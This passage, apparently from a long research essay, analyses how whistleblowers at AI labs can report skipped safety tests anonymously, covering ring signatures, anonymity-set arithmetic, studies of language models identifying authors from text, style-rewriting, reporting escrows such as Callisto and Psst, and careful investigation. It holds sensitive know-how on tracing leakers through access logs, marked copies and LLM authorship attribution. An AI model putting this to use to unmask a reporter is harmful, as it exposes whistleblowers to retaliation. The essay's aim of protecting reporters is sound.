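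A better option for most channels is to block abusive senders without identifying them. *Wispy Haunting zk-Promises* applies this idea to anonymous messages in group chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Each user's device stores a private record of their standing, including any bans. A moderator who objects to a message can post a penalty to a public bulletin. The sender must apply the penalty to their own record, and uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that they have followed the rules. But a company shouldn't moderate reports about itself, because it could ban an engineer for sending an inconvenient one.

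The engineer may also want to prove authorship later. Under SB 53, for example, an employee who sues over retaliation has to show that they made the report. Rivest and colleagues describe a version of the ring signature in which the signer generates the other members' random numbers from a secret seed. Publishing the seed proves who signed. This version makes anonymity slightly weaker, because an attacker with enough computing power could search for the seed. The engineer would also have to keep the seed where the company couldn't find it.

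The case for letting anyone unmask a sender is weak for reports about safety frameworks. An investigator can check a claim about a skipped test against the logs, regardless of who made it, and dismiss it if it is false. The case is stronger for accusations about someone's private conduct, where the sender's word may be the only evidence. A company that uses one hotline for both kinds of report could reasonably apply different unmasking rules to each.

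### What a staff proof cannot show

A staff proof is evidence that the sender works at the lab, but an honest employee can still be wrong about what they report. The proof also doesn't show that the sender works on testing, or that nobody stole the key.

The engineer could make the proof more persuasive by choosing a ring that contains only testing staff. *Ring Signatures* (Bender, Katz and Morselli, 2005) points out that signers have fine control over their anonymity. But a narrower ring leaves the engineer fewer people to hide among. If the ring is wider, a regulator may learn little about whether the sender could have seen the test logs.

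The proof also can't protect the engineer from what the report contains, because the version number and test date would still narrow the 40 names to six. Even a vaguer report may not protect them. Richter and Kusner (2026) warn in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* that when few employees had access to the information, the start of an audit can itself reveal who probably reported. The signature would still hide which of the six wrote the report, but their manager may already have a good idea who did.

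## How reporters on small teams are identified from what they know

Suppose the engineer's lab has 3,000 staff. Only five people have opened the record showing that the team skipped a test, not counting the manager who signed it. The engineer reports the skipped test through Tor, from a personal device, with a valid staff proof. The company can't trace the message, but it can look up who opened the record, which rules out nearly everyone else.

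The anonymity set is now five people. If the company has no reason to suspect one more than another, each has a 20% chance of being the source.

### How suspicion divides among five people

The company usually has a reason to suspect some people more than others. Suppose the engineer and one colleague had already objected to the missing test in meetings, and the manager judges each of them four times as likely to report as any of the other three. The weights are then 4, 4, 1, 1 and 1, which add to 11. The two objectors each have a 4/11 (36%) chance of being the source, and the others each have a 1/11 (9%) chance.

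The factor of four is invented but plausible. It gives the two objectors a combined share of 73%, close to the three-quarters of SEC award recipients who first tried to raise the matter internally, though those recipients were successful tipsters from other industries.

Entropy measures how much uncertainty is left about the source. To calculate it, multiply each person's probability *p* by log₂(1/*p*) and add up the results:

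2 × 4/11 × log₂(11/4) + 3 × 1/11 × log₂(11) ≈ 1.06 + 0.94 = 2.0 bits

Two bits is the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely people, so being one of these five suspects protects the reporter about as well as being one of four equally likely ones. The uncertainty would be 2.3 bits if all five were equally suspect, and 11.6 bits if the whole staff of 3,000 were. The access log therefore removed more than nine bits of uncertainty, and the objections in meetings removed only about 0.3.

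Entropy is an average, and here it understates how exposed the engineer is. Someone with a 36% chance of being the source is as exposed as if there were fewer than three equally likely suspects.

A 36% suspicion would be weak evidence in court, but a manager doesn't need proof to give someone a poor review. A manager who punishes one of the two objectors has a 64% chance of picking the wrong person. Punishing both would reach the real reporter 73% of the time and would always hurt at least one innocent person.

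The calculation also assumes that the source must be one of the five. But any of them could have mentioned the missing test to a friend at lunch, and the friend could have reported it. If the company puts the chance of that at one in four, the probability that the engineer is the source drops from 36% to 27%. Reporters are therefore somewhat harder to identify when staff talk freely about their work.

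### Logs, marked copies and dates

Document systems commonly record who opened a file and when, and some also record searches, downloads and printing. The ChatGPT-based tool that The Decoder described could then automatically trace the engineer's report to the record from the report's text alone. There is little other public reporting on how AI companies search for leakers.

Logs of who opened a record omit colleagues who saw it on somebody else's screen and include people who opened it by accident and never read it.

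A company can also give each reader a slightly different copy of a document. Choosing one or two spaces after each of twelve sentences gives 2¹² = 4,096 distinct copies, enough for all 3,000 staff. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said in 2022 that his car company Tesla had once caught a leaker by sending differently spaced emails. There appears to be no public account of an AI company marking its safety records this way, but it would take little effort.

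The engineer can avoid being traced by most identifying marks by describing the record in new words and attaching nothing. This doesn't work if the company changes the facts in each reader's copy, such as the number of test questions. Those changes are difficult to make in a working test log because the team needs the real numbers.

Dates narrow the set further. If four people read the record in early March and the fifth opened it the afternoon before the report arrived, the manager will suspect the fifth first. A report can also reveal when its author last saw the record. If the manager corrected a version number on Wednesday and the report gives the old one, the author probably last read the record before the correction.

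### Identifying the writer from the text

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., November 2026) showed that leading language models can often name the author of a text they have never seen. The researchers gave each model one text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, writing samples or list of candidates.

The study's largest test used 15,136 reviews of papers submitted to ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49% and GPT-6.1 Sol for 22%. The models seldom refused to try. Fable's confidence also helped indicate which of its answers were right. On the study's public texts, it was right 87% of the time when its confidence was 25% or higher.

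The 3,342 reviewers were machine-learning researchers, and AI labs hire many such people. However, the models could recognise only people whose writing was probably in their training data. Desai and colleagues had Fable rate its familiarity with each reviewer's name from 0 to 3. It then identified 76% of reviews by people it had rated 3 and none by people it had rated 0. An engineer with a popular blog is therefore at risk of being identified by anyone who has the report and a good model, while a colleague who has published nothing is fairly safe from this method.

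The colleague is less safe from the employer, which has a short list of suspects and years of their emails and chat messages. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) measured how much writing samples help identify an author. Its system combined GPT-4.1, by now an old model, with counts of features such as sentence length, punctuation and vocabulary. The system had to decide whether a particular journalist had written a news article, as was true of half the test articles. Its F1 score (maximum 1), which penalises both missed and false identifications, rose from 0.67 with ten earlier articles to 0.83 with 500. Most of the gain came from the first 300. When the system had to choose among three journalists, the score fell to 0.60.

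Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, used pools of five candidates, as in the engineer's case. They gave a model only the title and abstract of a scientific paper and had it rank five researchers in the same field, one of whom was an author. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, ranked the true author first 42% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Twenty graduate researchers did so 11% of the time on the same task. Because that is worse than chance, it is weak evidence of how well the engineer's own colleagues would do.

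Gloire and Mitra also counted how many candidates the model needed to reach a combined confidence of 50%. It needed about two on average, and the true author was among them 62% of the time. With a harder set of candidates, whose work overlapped more closely, it needed almost three, and the true author was among them only about half the time. The five people on the engineer's list do nearly the same job, so the harder test is probably the better guide to their case.

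Even a mediocre identification matters when combined with other clues. Suppose the company runs a model that is right 42% of the time and whose errors fall evenly on the other four people. The model is 2.9 times as likely to pick the engineer if the engineer wrote the report as if somebody else did (0.42 against 0.145). If it picks the engineer, the engineer's weight rises from 4 to 11.6, and the probability that the engineer wrote the report rises from 36% to 62%. If it wrongly picks one of the three who never objected, that person's probability rises from 9% to 22%.

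In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes how Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished draft. It failed to identify a friend who had written little online, and instead guessed two other people from the same chat group, one of them Piper. She suspects that friends pick up one another's writing habits. Colleagues who write documents together may do the same, so the model could attribute a report to whichever of them has published the most. Piper also found that many of the model's explanations for its guesses were nonsense, which a manager looking for confirmation might not notice.

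None of these experiments gave a current model the messages of five close colleagues, which an employer would have. I expect such a model would do better with those messages than Qwen2.5-72B did with titles and abstracts, but reports are often short, and short texts are harder to attribute. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Fable identified who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

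The facts a text mentions in passing can also identify its author. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent summaries of what 338 people had posted on Hacker News, a technology forum, without their names or links. Using web search, the agent correctly identified 67% of them and named the wrong person in 25 cases, at a cost of one to four dollars per attempt. These people had linked their profiles to their real names, so they were probably easier to find than a careful whistleblower.

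In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's comments about films into two sets and tried to match the sets. At a setting where 90% of the proposed matches were correct, they correctly matched 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. The same risk grows as an engineer answers a case handler's questions over several months under one case number.

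### Does rewriting the report help?

The engineer could ask a language model to rewrite the report before sending it. Asking the model to remove the writer's habits helps more than just asking it to paraphrase. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a model five samples of a person's writing and had it list the person's habits of tone, vocabulary, sentence length and punctuation, then rewrite a text to suppress them.

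| Study and type of text | Measure of identification | Original | Plain paraphrase | Rewrite aimed at style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Zhang, news articles | F1 score, one suspect | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Khan and colleagues, blog posts | F1 score, 10 authors | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Khan and colleagues, online reviews | F1 score, 9 authors | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Desai and colleagues, private peer reviews | Share of authors named | 41% | Not tested | 15% |
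| Desai and colleagues, research papers | Share of authors named by Opus 5.5 | 35% | Not tested | 31% |

The research papers barely benefited, probably because their content revealed who wrote them. The engineer's report has the same problem, because changing its style can't hide that its author had read the record.

The employer can also adapt by training a classifier on rewritten text. When Khan and colleagues retrained theirs on rewritten reviews, its score recovered from 0.21 to 0.35. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) tests an attacker who has other writing by every candidate, much as an employer would. Its method rewrites each text towards the typical style of a group of similar writers, which makes individuals harder to tell apart. But on two of its three datasets, nearly all the rewriting methods it compared left similar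 levels of risk.

Rewriting can also damage the report. In one example from Khan and colleagues, an article "on human stupidity" became a piece about "human behavior patterns". A similar change could turn "the team did not run the test" into "testing may have been incomplete", so the engineer has to check every sentence. Recipients may also recognise the prose as AI-written and mistake the report for spam.

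For staff at AI companies, the most convenient language model often belongs to their employer, so an OpenAI engineer who pastes the report into ChatGPT sends it to OpenAI. Khan and colleagues used a version of Llama with three billion parameters, which is small enough to run offline on an ordinary personal laptop.

Models can also forge a person's writing style. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write comments in the style of Reddit users, given only their usernames and the forum. Of the users who were familiar to it and whom it could identify from real comments, it later attributed at least one of its own imitations to the imitated user for 45%. A malicious employee could therefore use a model to write a report that sounds like a colleague. Companies have good reason not to treat a match in style as proof, and an accused employee can argue that the style was forged.

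### The dismissals at OpenAI

Staff can be fired after inquiries into how they handle information, even when nobody has reported anonymously. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Sinkewicz (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*.

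According to ABC News, OpenAI said it had dismissed them for a "breach of trust" after an investigation, not over safety concerns, but did not specify what they had done.

The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, dispute this account. Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate a security incident. He said talking to METR was his job. According to their letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Koch also reports that, by Wang's account, she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes. It is unclear whether the email affected OpenAI's decision.

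This case did not involve anonymous reporting, so it shows only what an internal inquiry into information handling can lead to, not how OpenAI treats anonymous reporters. An engineer who copies a test log to support a report could face such an inquiry for the copying, however the company responds to the report.

### Who may use the channel

LawAI warns that reporters are easier to identify when a channel is restricted to covered employees, the staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. The effect depends on the report. Suppose 150 of the lab's 3,000 staff are covered employees, and somebody writes only that the company is not following its safety framework. Restricting the channel reduces the possible senders from 3,000 to 150, a loss of 4.3 bits of anonymity. The engineer's detailed report could only have come from the five people who opened the record. If all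 five were covered employees, the restriction would not narrow the set further, but if two worked in product operations and were not covered, it would reduce the set to three.

LawAI's point is therefore strongest for vague reports, which is awkward because being vague is one of the few precautions a reporter can take alone.

Opening the channel to all staff and contractors has relatively small drawbacks. The company would receive more complaints about unrelated matters and would need people to sort them. It might also hear from contractors who run safety tests and would otherwise have no internal channel. But contractors would take a larger risk than employees, since SB 53 does not protect them and a company can decline to renew their contracts.

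The benefit also depends on who uses the channel. If almost all serious safety reports come from the safety teams, the company will suspect those teams first, and the other 2,850 people will provide less cover than they would if all staff were equally likely to report.

### Leaving out detail

The engineer can control how much of the record the report reveals. The numbers below are invented, but the trade-off is real.

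| What the report contains | People who could have written it | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The company is breaking its safety framework | 3,000 | Very little |
| A required test is missing for the coming launch | 200 | Check every required test against the original logs |
| A required biological test is missing for the coming launch | 40 | Check the biological tests against the original logs |
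| The version number and date of the skipped test | 5 | Go straight to the record |

The second version seems to be the best compromise. If the framework requires 30 tests, a competent investigator could check all 30 before the launch, and the engineer would be one of 200 possible authors. The engineer does need to request a comparison with the original logs, because an investigator who read only the launch record would see every test marked complete and close the case.

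A vague report is easier to ignore. A case handler with ten other reports may put off one that names no test, and a hostile handler can dismiss it as gossip. The engineer could start with the vaguer second version and supply the date only if the handler asks for it. This delays the exposure until somebody has taken the report seriously, but once the engineer gives the date, the number of people who could have written it is back to five. Even without the date, the company can narrow the 200 by asking who had objected before.

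### Reporting a category of problem

A company could build vagueness into the form by replacing the blank box with a list of problems, such as "required test not run" or "test run on the wrong model version". The engineer would tick one and select the launch. The report would then contain no writing style to compare, and the engineer couldn't accidentally mention a detail that only five people knew.

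A form with a fixed list of options gives the investigator an allegation with no explanation. The engineer may have misread the framework, or another team may have run the test and filed the results elsewhere. A sentence or two would have settled this, but without them somebody has to search the logs. A fixed list also omits dangers that its designers did not foresee, so the form would still need a text box, with a warning that using it makes the author easier to identify.

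Categories work best for problems that an investigator can check without the reporter's help, such as a missing test. They work less well for a worry that a manager is quietly pressuring staff to soften their conclusions, because the evidence is in a few conversations and the people involved would recognise any useful description of them.

### Waiting

If the engineer waits before reporting, more people will have read the record. With two new readers each week, the number grows from five to 15 in five weeks. The estimated chance that the engineer is the source then falls from 36% to 19%, still assuming that each of the two objectors is four times as likely to be the source as any other reader. A longer gap between reading the record and reporting it also looks less suspicious.

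In this case the launch is a week away, so waiting five weeks would mean reporting the missing test a month after release. A late report may still be worth making, since the company could then run the test and add safeguards, but waiting would miss the best chance to prevent harm. Waiting is better suited to a long-running practice, such as skipping the same test for every model.

New readers may also never open the record, and the engineer can't easily tell whether any have, because checking could leave an entry in another log. The engineer might instead wait for a colleague to report the same thing. An escrow can hold each report until the other arrives, so that neither person has to come forward first.

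### Giving more people routine access

The company can enlarge the set of possible sources before anybody has something to report. If 60 people across the safety, security and product teams routinely read the test records, and the same two object, the weights add up to 66. The engineer's chance of being the source falls from 36% to 6%, and each of the 58 people who didn't object has a 1.5% chance. The report can still include the version number and the date, so the investigator loses no detail. With more readers, someone is also more likely to notice that a test is missing.

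Access logs can narrow down who sent a report, even when many people have permission to open the file. If 60 people may read a record and only five open it, the company has a list of five. Emailing the records to all 60 every week would be better, because everyone would then have received the same information. The emails have to start before the problem arises, since the company can rule out anyone who first saw the record after the report arrived.

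Sending the full record of a biological test to more people would be a security risk, because it might contain dangerous questions and answers, and each additional reader could leak them or have an account stolen. The weekly email could instead list only the name of each test, the model version, the date and whether the team completed it. That would be enough to expose the skipped test if the software filled in the list directly from the test logs. If the manager filled it in by hand and falsely marked the test complete, 60 people would read the email but only the same five would know that the test had been skipped.

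## Holding reports in escrow until a second person comes forward

All five people who opened the record of the skipped test may be willing to report it together, but not to go first. Economists call this the penguin problem. Hungry penguins gather at the edge of the ice because a killer whale may be in the water, and each waits for another to dive in and find out.

An information escrow is meant to break the deadlock by having a trusted intermediary hold each report until a second one about the same matter arrives.

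*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey in which 82% of AI workers had stayed quiet in a meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky. A marketing agency ran the survey, so the figure deserves little weight. It also doesn't measure how often two silent colleagues had the same concern, which is the only case where an escrow can help.

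### Ayres and Unkovic's proposal

The legal scholars Ayres and Unkovic (2012) developed the idea in *Information Escrows*, mainly for sexual harassment at universities. They argue that victims hesitate to complain first because a lone accuser is easier to discredit and punish, and because some victims are unsure whether what happened to them counts as harassment until they hear that others objected too. AI staff who doubt their own judgement of a safety problem are in a similar position.

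A depositor doesn't know whether their report is the first or the second, so investigators can be fairly confident that the second wasn't copied from the first. Matching details therefore make both reports more credible. This advantage is smaller if the team has already discussed the violation among themselves.

Ayres and Unkovic simulated how an escrow would change the chance of an investigation. They assumed that 10% of victims would complain directly if there were no escrow. Once there is one, 5% of those direct complainants use it instead, and so do 15% of the people who would otherwise have stayed silent. Each victim then has a 9.5% chance of complaining directly, a 14% chance of depositing a report and a 76.5% chance of doing nothing. With *n* victims and a threshold of two reports, the chance of an investigation is

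1 − (0.765ⁿ + *n* × 0.14 × 0.765ⁿ⁻¹)

The terms in brackets cover the two cases in which no investigation starts, where either nobody deposits a report or only one person does. The simulation covered up to four victims. The last row below applies the same formula to the five people who opened the engineer's record.

| People who could report | Chance of investigation without escrow | Chance with escrow | Deposits that never find a match |
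|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 19% | 20% | 86% |
| 3 | 27% | 31% | 74% |
| 4 | 34% | 41% | 64% |
| 5 | 41% | 50% | 55% |

The gain for five people is worthwhile, but more than half of the deposited reports would still never leave escrow. Raising the threshold to three would cut the chance of an investigation back to 41%, no better than having no escrow. Ayres and Unkovic also favour a threshold of two.

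An escrow can make investigations less likely where people already report freely. When the simulation assumed that 70% of victims would complain directly, adding an escrow lowered the average chance of an investigation from 94.6% to 93.8%, because some of those complaints waited for a match instead.

The simulation's inputs are guesses the two scholars collected by informally asking professors and students, and nobody knows the equivalent numbers for AI staff. In the simulation, all victims also decide at the same moment whether to report, so no deposit has to wait for a match, but the engineer's colleague has only a week to act. A serial harasser keeps creating new potential reporters, whereas a skipped test is a single event that few people may ever learn about.

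Escrows for other purposes have had mixed results. In 2004, 773 Yale students entered 5,143 names into a dating escrow, which found 856 mutual matches. In Nebraska, litigants deposited 252 settlement offers in an escrow for lawsuits, and only one led to a settlement. An engineer usually has one violation to report, and so has fewer chances of a match than the students, who named more than six people each on average.

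### How Callisto matches encrypted reports

Callisto is an American nonprofit that runs an escrow for survivors of sexual assault. In its original campus version, described in Data & Society's *Databite No. 56*, a match sent the reports to the authorities. Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *Callisto*, set out a newer design that sends them to lawyers and uses encryption to stop anyone reading a report before there is a match. It works as follows:

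1. The user enters an identifier for the accused person, such as an email address, phone number or social media link. The user's browser exchanges messages with a key server and ends up with a long, random-looking code. The same identifier always produces the same code, but the server never learns the identifier.
2. From the code, the browser calculates a label and two secret numbers, *a* and *k*. The secret numbers define a straight line, *y* = *ax* + *k*.
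3. The browser encrypts the user's account of the incident with a fresh key, then encrypts that key with *k*.
4. It calculates one point on the line, taking *x* from the user's account ID. It encrypts the point and the locked key so that only Callisto's outside lawyers can open them, and uploads everything along with the label.
5. Callisto's database server regularly searches for two entries with the same label. It can tell that they name the same person, but not whom.
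6. A lawyer decrypts the two points and uses them to work out *k*, which unlocks both accounts.

The last step works because it takes two points to determine a line. Suppose the line is *y* = 3*x* + 10 and the two users have *x* values of 2 and 5. Their points are (2, 16) and (5, 25). The slope is (25 − 16)/(5 − 2) = 3, so the intercept *k* is 16 − 3 × 2 = 10. The real system does the same arithmetic with numbers about 77 digits long. Someone who submits twice from one account produces the same point both times, which isn't enough to find *k*.

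After a match, a Callisto attorney sees only each user's state of residence, the type of misconduct and the industry of the accused. The attorney uses these to assign each user a separate outside lawyer, who reads the full entry, contacts the user and explains the options. The lawyers may introduce the users to each other, but nothing goes to the authorities automatically. Callisto's staff can't decrypt the entries, so a court order against the nonprofit would produce only encrypted data. Attorney-client privilege should protect what the lawyers read.

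The key server's secret is the system's weak point, because an attacker who had it could test possible names one by one against the stored entries. Callisto therefore splits the secret between two servers and limits how quickly anyone can request codes.

Callisto's early campus version ran at 12 colleges, and its users were reportedly six times as likely to report an assault. People who seek out a reporting website are probably already more inclined to report, so the escrow can't account for the whole difference. Callisto says its current service is open to anyone in the United States with an active college email address.

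### Psst's safe for technology workers

Psst, a nonprofit, offers a similar service to technology and government insiders, including AI staff. It launched its online safe in January 2025, as TIME reported. That year it had five employees and a network of outside lawyers, according to Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*.

The engineer describes the problem and picks one of three options. Psst can keep the entry encrypted until someone else deposits a similar one, send it to its lawyers immediately, or store it privately with a date stamp. The date-stamped entry could later help prove what the engineer knew before the launch.

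According to its terms, Psst's legal team currently matches entries by hand. Depositors can tag an entry with their organisation, their department and the type of concern, and the team compares the tags. If two entries look alike, a lawyer decrypts both to check, then contacts each depositor to discuss their legal options. Neither depositor learns who the other is or what they wrote. According to TIME, Psst puts the two in touch only if both agree, and they might then bring a lawsuit together.

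Callisto's encryption prevents its lawyers from reading a report until a second one arrives. Psst's lawyers appear able to decrypt an entry at any time, so a depositor who chooses to wait for a match has to trust them not to look. In exchange, the depositor gets a human reader who can recognise that two differently worded entries describe the same problem.

Psst plans to replace manual matching with an automated system. Psst's *About US* advertises for an engineer to build the next version using sealed processors like those Trapp's team prototyped. Psst's *Safe* still describes automatic pattern matching as a future feature. Psst does not appear to have published how many entries it has received or matched.

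### Matching violations instead of people

Callisto can match reports automatically because two victims of the same person can both enter that person's phone number. Two engineers who describe the same skipped test will almost never use identical words, and changing a single character produces a completely different label. Matching on the company's name would link their reports, but at a lab with 3,000 staff it would also link unrelated complaints. *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst*, from ASML, the Harvard lab that works with Psst, describes a safe that stores reports by company, so somebody still has to decide which reports belong together.

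A lab's safety framework could supply better categories. If it requires 30 tests before each launch, staff could select the launch and the test from a list, and Callisto's method would work on those selections. Matching would fail if one engineer selected the biological test and another selected "inaccurate launch record" for the same incident. Broader categories would match these two reports, but also reports that differ greatly in seriousness. Ayres and Unkovic warn that a match between such unequal allegations leaves the person with the more serious one effectively alone, even though they used the escrow to avoid that.

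A short list would also undermine the encryption, because anyone who can guess an identifier can request its code and calculate *k*. Guessing one accused person out of millions is hard, but guessing one test out of 30 takes at most 30 tries. A lawyer with a user account and access to the stored entries could read a single report without waiting for a second.

For now, a human reader is the more realistic choice for safety reports. The reader would need technical knowledge as well as legal training, because the two entries might use different names for the same model version. A human could also connect reports that don't match at all. One person might know that the team never ran the test, and another that the launch record lists it as complete. Neither fact is alarming alone. Semafor reports that companies increasingly split up information so that fewer employees have all of it. Psst invites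 people to deposit such fragments "like pieces of a puzzle".

### When no second report comes

With a launch a week away, the engineer can't wait indefinitely for a colleague. The simplest remedy is to let the engineer release the report alone at any time. Ayres and Unkovic recommend this, but would bar depositors from withdrawing a report for a year or two, so that people can't deposit one briefly to learn whether somebody else has. Callisto, by contrast, lets users delete their entries. Psst lets users choose from the start not to wait for a second person, and AIWI's *Psst.org* says it can fast-track urgent cases. It normally aims to reply within three business days, which would use up much of the engineer's week.

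The system could release the report automatically at a deadline, for example two days before the launch. This is untested for safety reports. The engineer would have to accept in advance that the report might go out before anyone else comes forward, and that would deter some people from depositing one. Asking the engineer again at the deadline would be kinder, but would fail if they didn't log in.

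A lower threshold for severe risks is also untested. Lowering it from two reports to one turns the escrow into an ordinary reporting channel in the cases where a company may search hardest for the source. Someone also has to decide which risks are severe. Many reporters will label their own reports severe if the choice is theirs, and anyone else would have to unseal a report to judge it. A reasonable compromise would be to let an outside lawyer and a technical expert read a single severe report immediately, but require a second report or the reporter's consent before anyone tells the company.

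Letting each person set their own threshold, as in a rival escrow design described by Rajan and colleagues, can delay the release of reports. Suppose five people know about the test and deposit reports in turn, with thresholds of 4, 99, 2, 3 and 4. The escrow releases nothing until the fifth report, when it can release all but the one with a threshold of 99. Callisto fixed its threshold at two partly because distressed users would have little basis for choosing a number.

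Publishing the number of waiting reports might encourage others to come forward. Ayres and Unkovic support this for large employers, but point out that a professor at Yale Law School who had just harassed a student could infer from one extra deposit that the student had reported it. A count of one for a lab's biological testing team would be just as revealing.

### How two reports change suspicion

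A second report makes the allegation harder to dismiss, but it also increases suspicion of each likely source. The two objectors each had a weight of 4 and the other three people each had a weight of 1, so with one report the engineer, who was one of the objectors, had a 4 in 11 (36%) chance of being the source.

If the company knows that two of the five reported independently, it can weigh each possible pair by multiplying the two people's weights. The pair of objectors gets 4 × 4 = 16, the six pairs with one objector get 4 each, and the three pairs with no objector get 1 each, for a total of 43. Pairs that include the engineer account for 28 of that 43, so the chance that the engineer is one of the sources rises to 65%. For each of the three who never objected, the chance rises from 9% to 23%.

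The engineer may still be safer in one respect, because a company that punishes two people who made the same allegation will find it harder to blame a personal grudge. Ayres and Unkovic expect an escrow to make blatant patterns of retaliation easier to prove, but they think it probably won't eliminate unofficial retaliation.

The escrow's lawyers could hide the number of sources by sending the company one combined report in their own words. For this to work, the same lawyers must also pass on reports from single sources, or the company will know that every report has at least two authors. They should also wait a random time after a match, so that the report's arrival doesn't point to whoever opened the record most recently. Neither precaution appears to have been tried for safety reports.

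A suspicious manager could also deposit a fake report about the skipped test and wait to see whether a lawyer calls about a match. A call would reveal that somebody on the team had reported it. Proof of employment wouldn't prevent this, because the manager works there. *Cryptography for #MeToo* proposes an escrow that can trace false accusations, but tracing could also expose honest reporters, as with traceable ring signatures. If a human reads the reports, the lawyer could describe the second report to the engineer in general terms and ask whether it sounds genuine before replying to the manager.

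## Investigating and answering a report without exposing its source

One email from an investigator can expose the engineer who reported the skipped test, however carefully they sent the report. Suppose a compliance officer reads the report and asks the manager for the record of that test. The manager now knows that somebody has complained about it. Only five other people have opened the record, and two of them objected in meetings, so the manager will probably suspect those two.

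If the officer asked for all of the quarter's test records, many more people could be the source. Suppose the company launched four models that quarter, each with 30 required tests, and 150 people have opened at least one of the 120 records. Most managers would learn nothing from the request. The manager who signed the false record would be nervous, but couldn't tell whether anyone had reported it, because the officer might be following up a complaint about another team.

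The wider search takes longer. If it takes ten minutes to compare one entry in a launch record with the original log, 120 comparisons take 20 hours. With the launch a week away, the officer could start with its 30 tests, which would take five hours, and check the older ones afterwards.

Document systems log what investigators read, so a broad request doesn't protect the source if the officer then opens only one of the files. A bulk copy of all 120 records from the staff who run the storage system is safer. The manager doesn't need to know about the request and can't alter the record before the officer sees it.

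The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has rules for inspectors in this position. Under NRC guidance from 2002, they are to read the whole case file before a visit and make sure they understand what identity protection the agency has given the reporter and what its limits are. Under related NRC guidance, they must not take any document during the inspection that may reveal who reported the problem. If the engineer were the only person who had exported the test log, an investigator who followed this rule would work from the original log instead of the exported copy.

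### Finding the same fact in another source

NRC inspectors also search the agency's files on a plant for anything relevant to the allegation. A second source is useful because investigators can point to it, instead of the report, as the reason for an inquiry.

A biological test leaves traces outside the team's records, such as the computing cluster's job history and any outside testers' invoices. If the job history shows no run on the final version of the model, the officer can ask the manager about that gap. Anyone who looks after the cluster might have noticed it, so the question doesn't point to the five people who opened the record.

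The officer should keep a sealed note of how the inquiry really began, because a company that disciplines the manager may later have to explain to a court why it looked at the cluster that week. Concealing the origin of an inquiry resembles parallel construction, a practice for which American drug investigators have drawn criticism because it hid the source of evidence from defendants.

The officer can often use logs to prove, without a witness, that a team skipped a test. But a gap in one cluster's history isn't proof, because another team may have run the test on different machines. The officer will probably have to talk to people at some point.

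### Interviews, delays and scheduled reviews

If the officer interviews only the engineer's team, everyone on it will know where the report came from. The officer could instead interview everyone who worked on tests for the launch, in alphabetical order, and ask them all which version they tested, where they saved the results, and whether anything worried them.

The interviewer should never ask who sent the report, and should tell people at the start not to volunteer that information. If asked, the engineer who sent it has to lie or identify themselves. Even hinting at it to a sympathetic interviewer may create a record. The NRC requires its inspectors to warn interviewees that it may use anything they say for official purposes, even if they consider it off the record.

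A review that staff already expect hides the source of a report better than a special round of interviews. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that outsiders regularly check whether AI companies follow their own frameworks. The two more demanding versions would take place every 12 months and include staff interviews. A reviewer who had received the engineer's report could add a question about model versions to the standard list without giving anyone reason to ask why.

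Employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management, according to Homewood and colleagues, who also expect some staff to censor themselves. To prevent theft, they recommend tracking which files reviewers read. That record would also show the company if a reviewer had taken an unusual interest in one test, which could help it identify the reporter. Reviewers can avoid this by opening the same kinds of file for every test.

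An investigator can also wait, so that the inquiry doesn't start the day after the engineer opened the record. The officer should copy the evidence first, in case somebody deletes it. With the launch a week away, the officer could instead ask the people who approve it to have all 30 tests checked against the logs before they decide, a precaution ordinary enough to begin the next morning.

### Asking the reporter which steps are dangerous

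The officer may not know that only one person exported the log, or that the engineer argued with the manager about it on Tuesday. The simplest way to check the planned steps is to send them to the secure inbox and ask which would identify the engineer. The engineer can answer "the second one" without explaining why.

Even that short answer reveals something about who the engineer is, and so does every other answer. If 40 people could have sent the report, a yes-or-no question that divides them evenly leaves 20, a second leaves 10 and a third leaves five. The most dangerous question is "How do you know?", which an investigator would naturally ask. "Where should we look?" is usually safer because several people could give the same answer.

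A company can reduce the risk of exposing an engineer who files a report by separating the case handler, who reads the inbox, from the investigator, who questions staff. The handler would keep the report private and give the investigator only an instruction, such as "check every test for this launch against the original logs". The investigator then couldn't let slip a detail that only the engineer knew. But the handler would need enough technical knowledge to turn a report into a sensible instruction.

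Many reporters never see the handler's questions. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. In the median organisation, reporters returned at least once to 31% of anonymous reports, up from 26% in 2024 but below the peak of 36% in 2019. The share who answered a question may be lower, since some may have returned without replying. The initial form should therefore ask reporters which investigative steps would identify them.

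### How often investigators confirm anonymous reports

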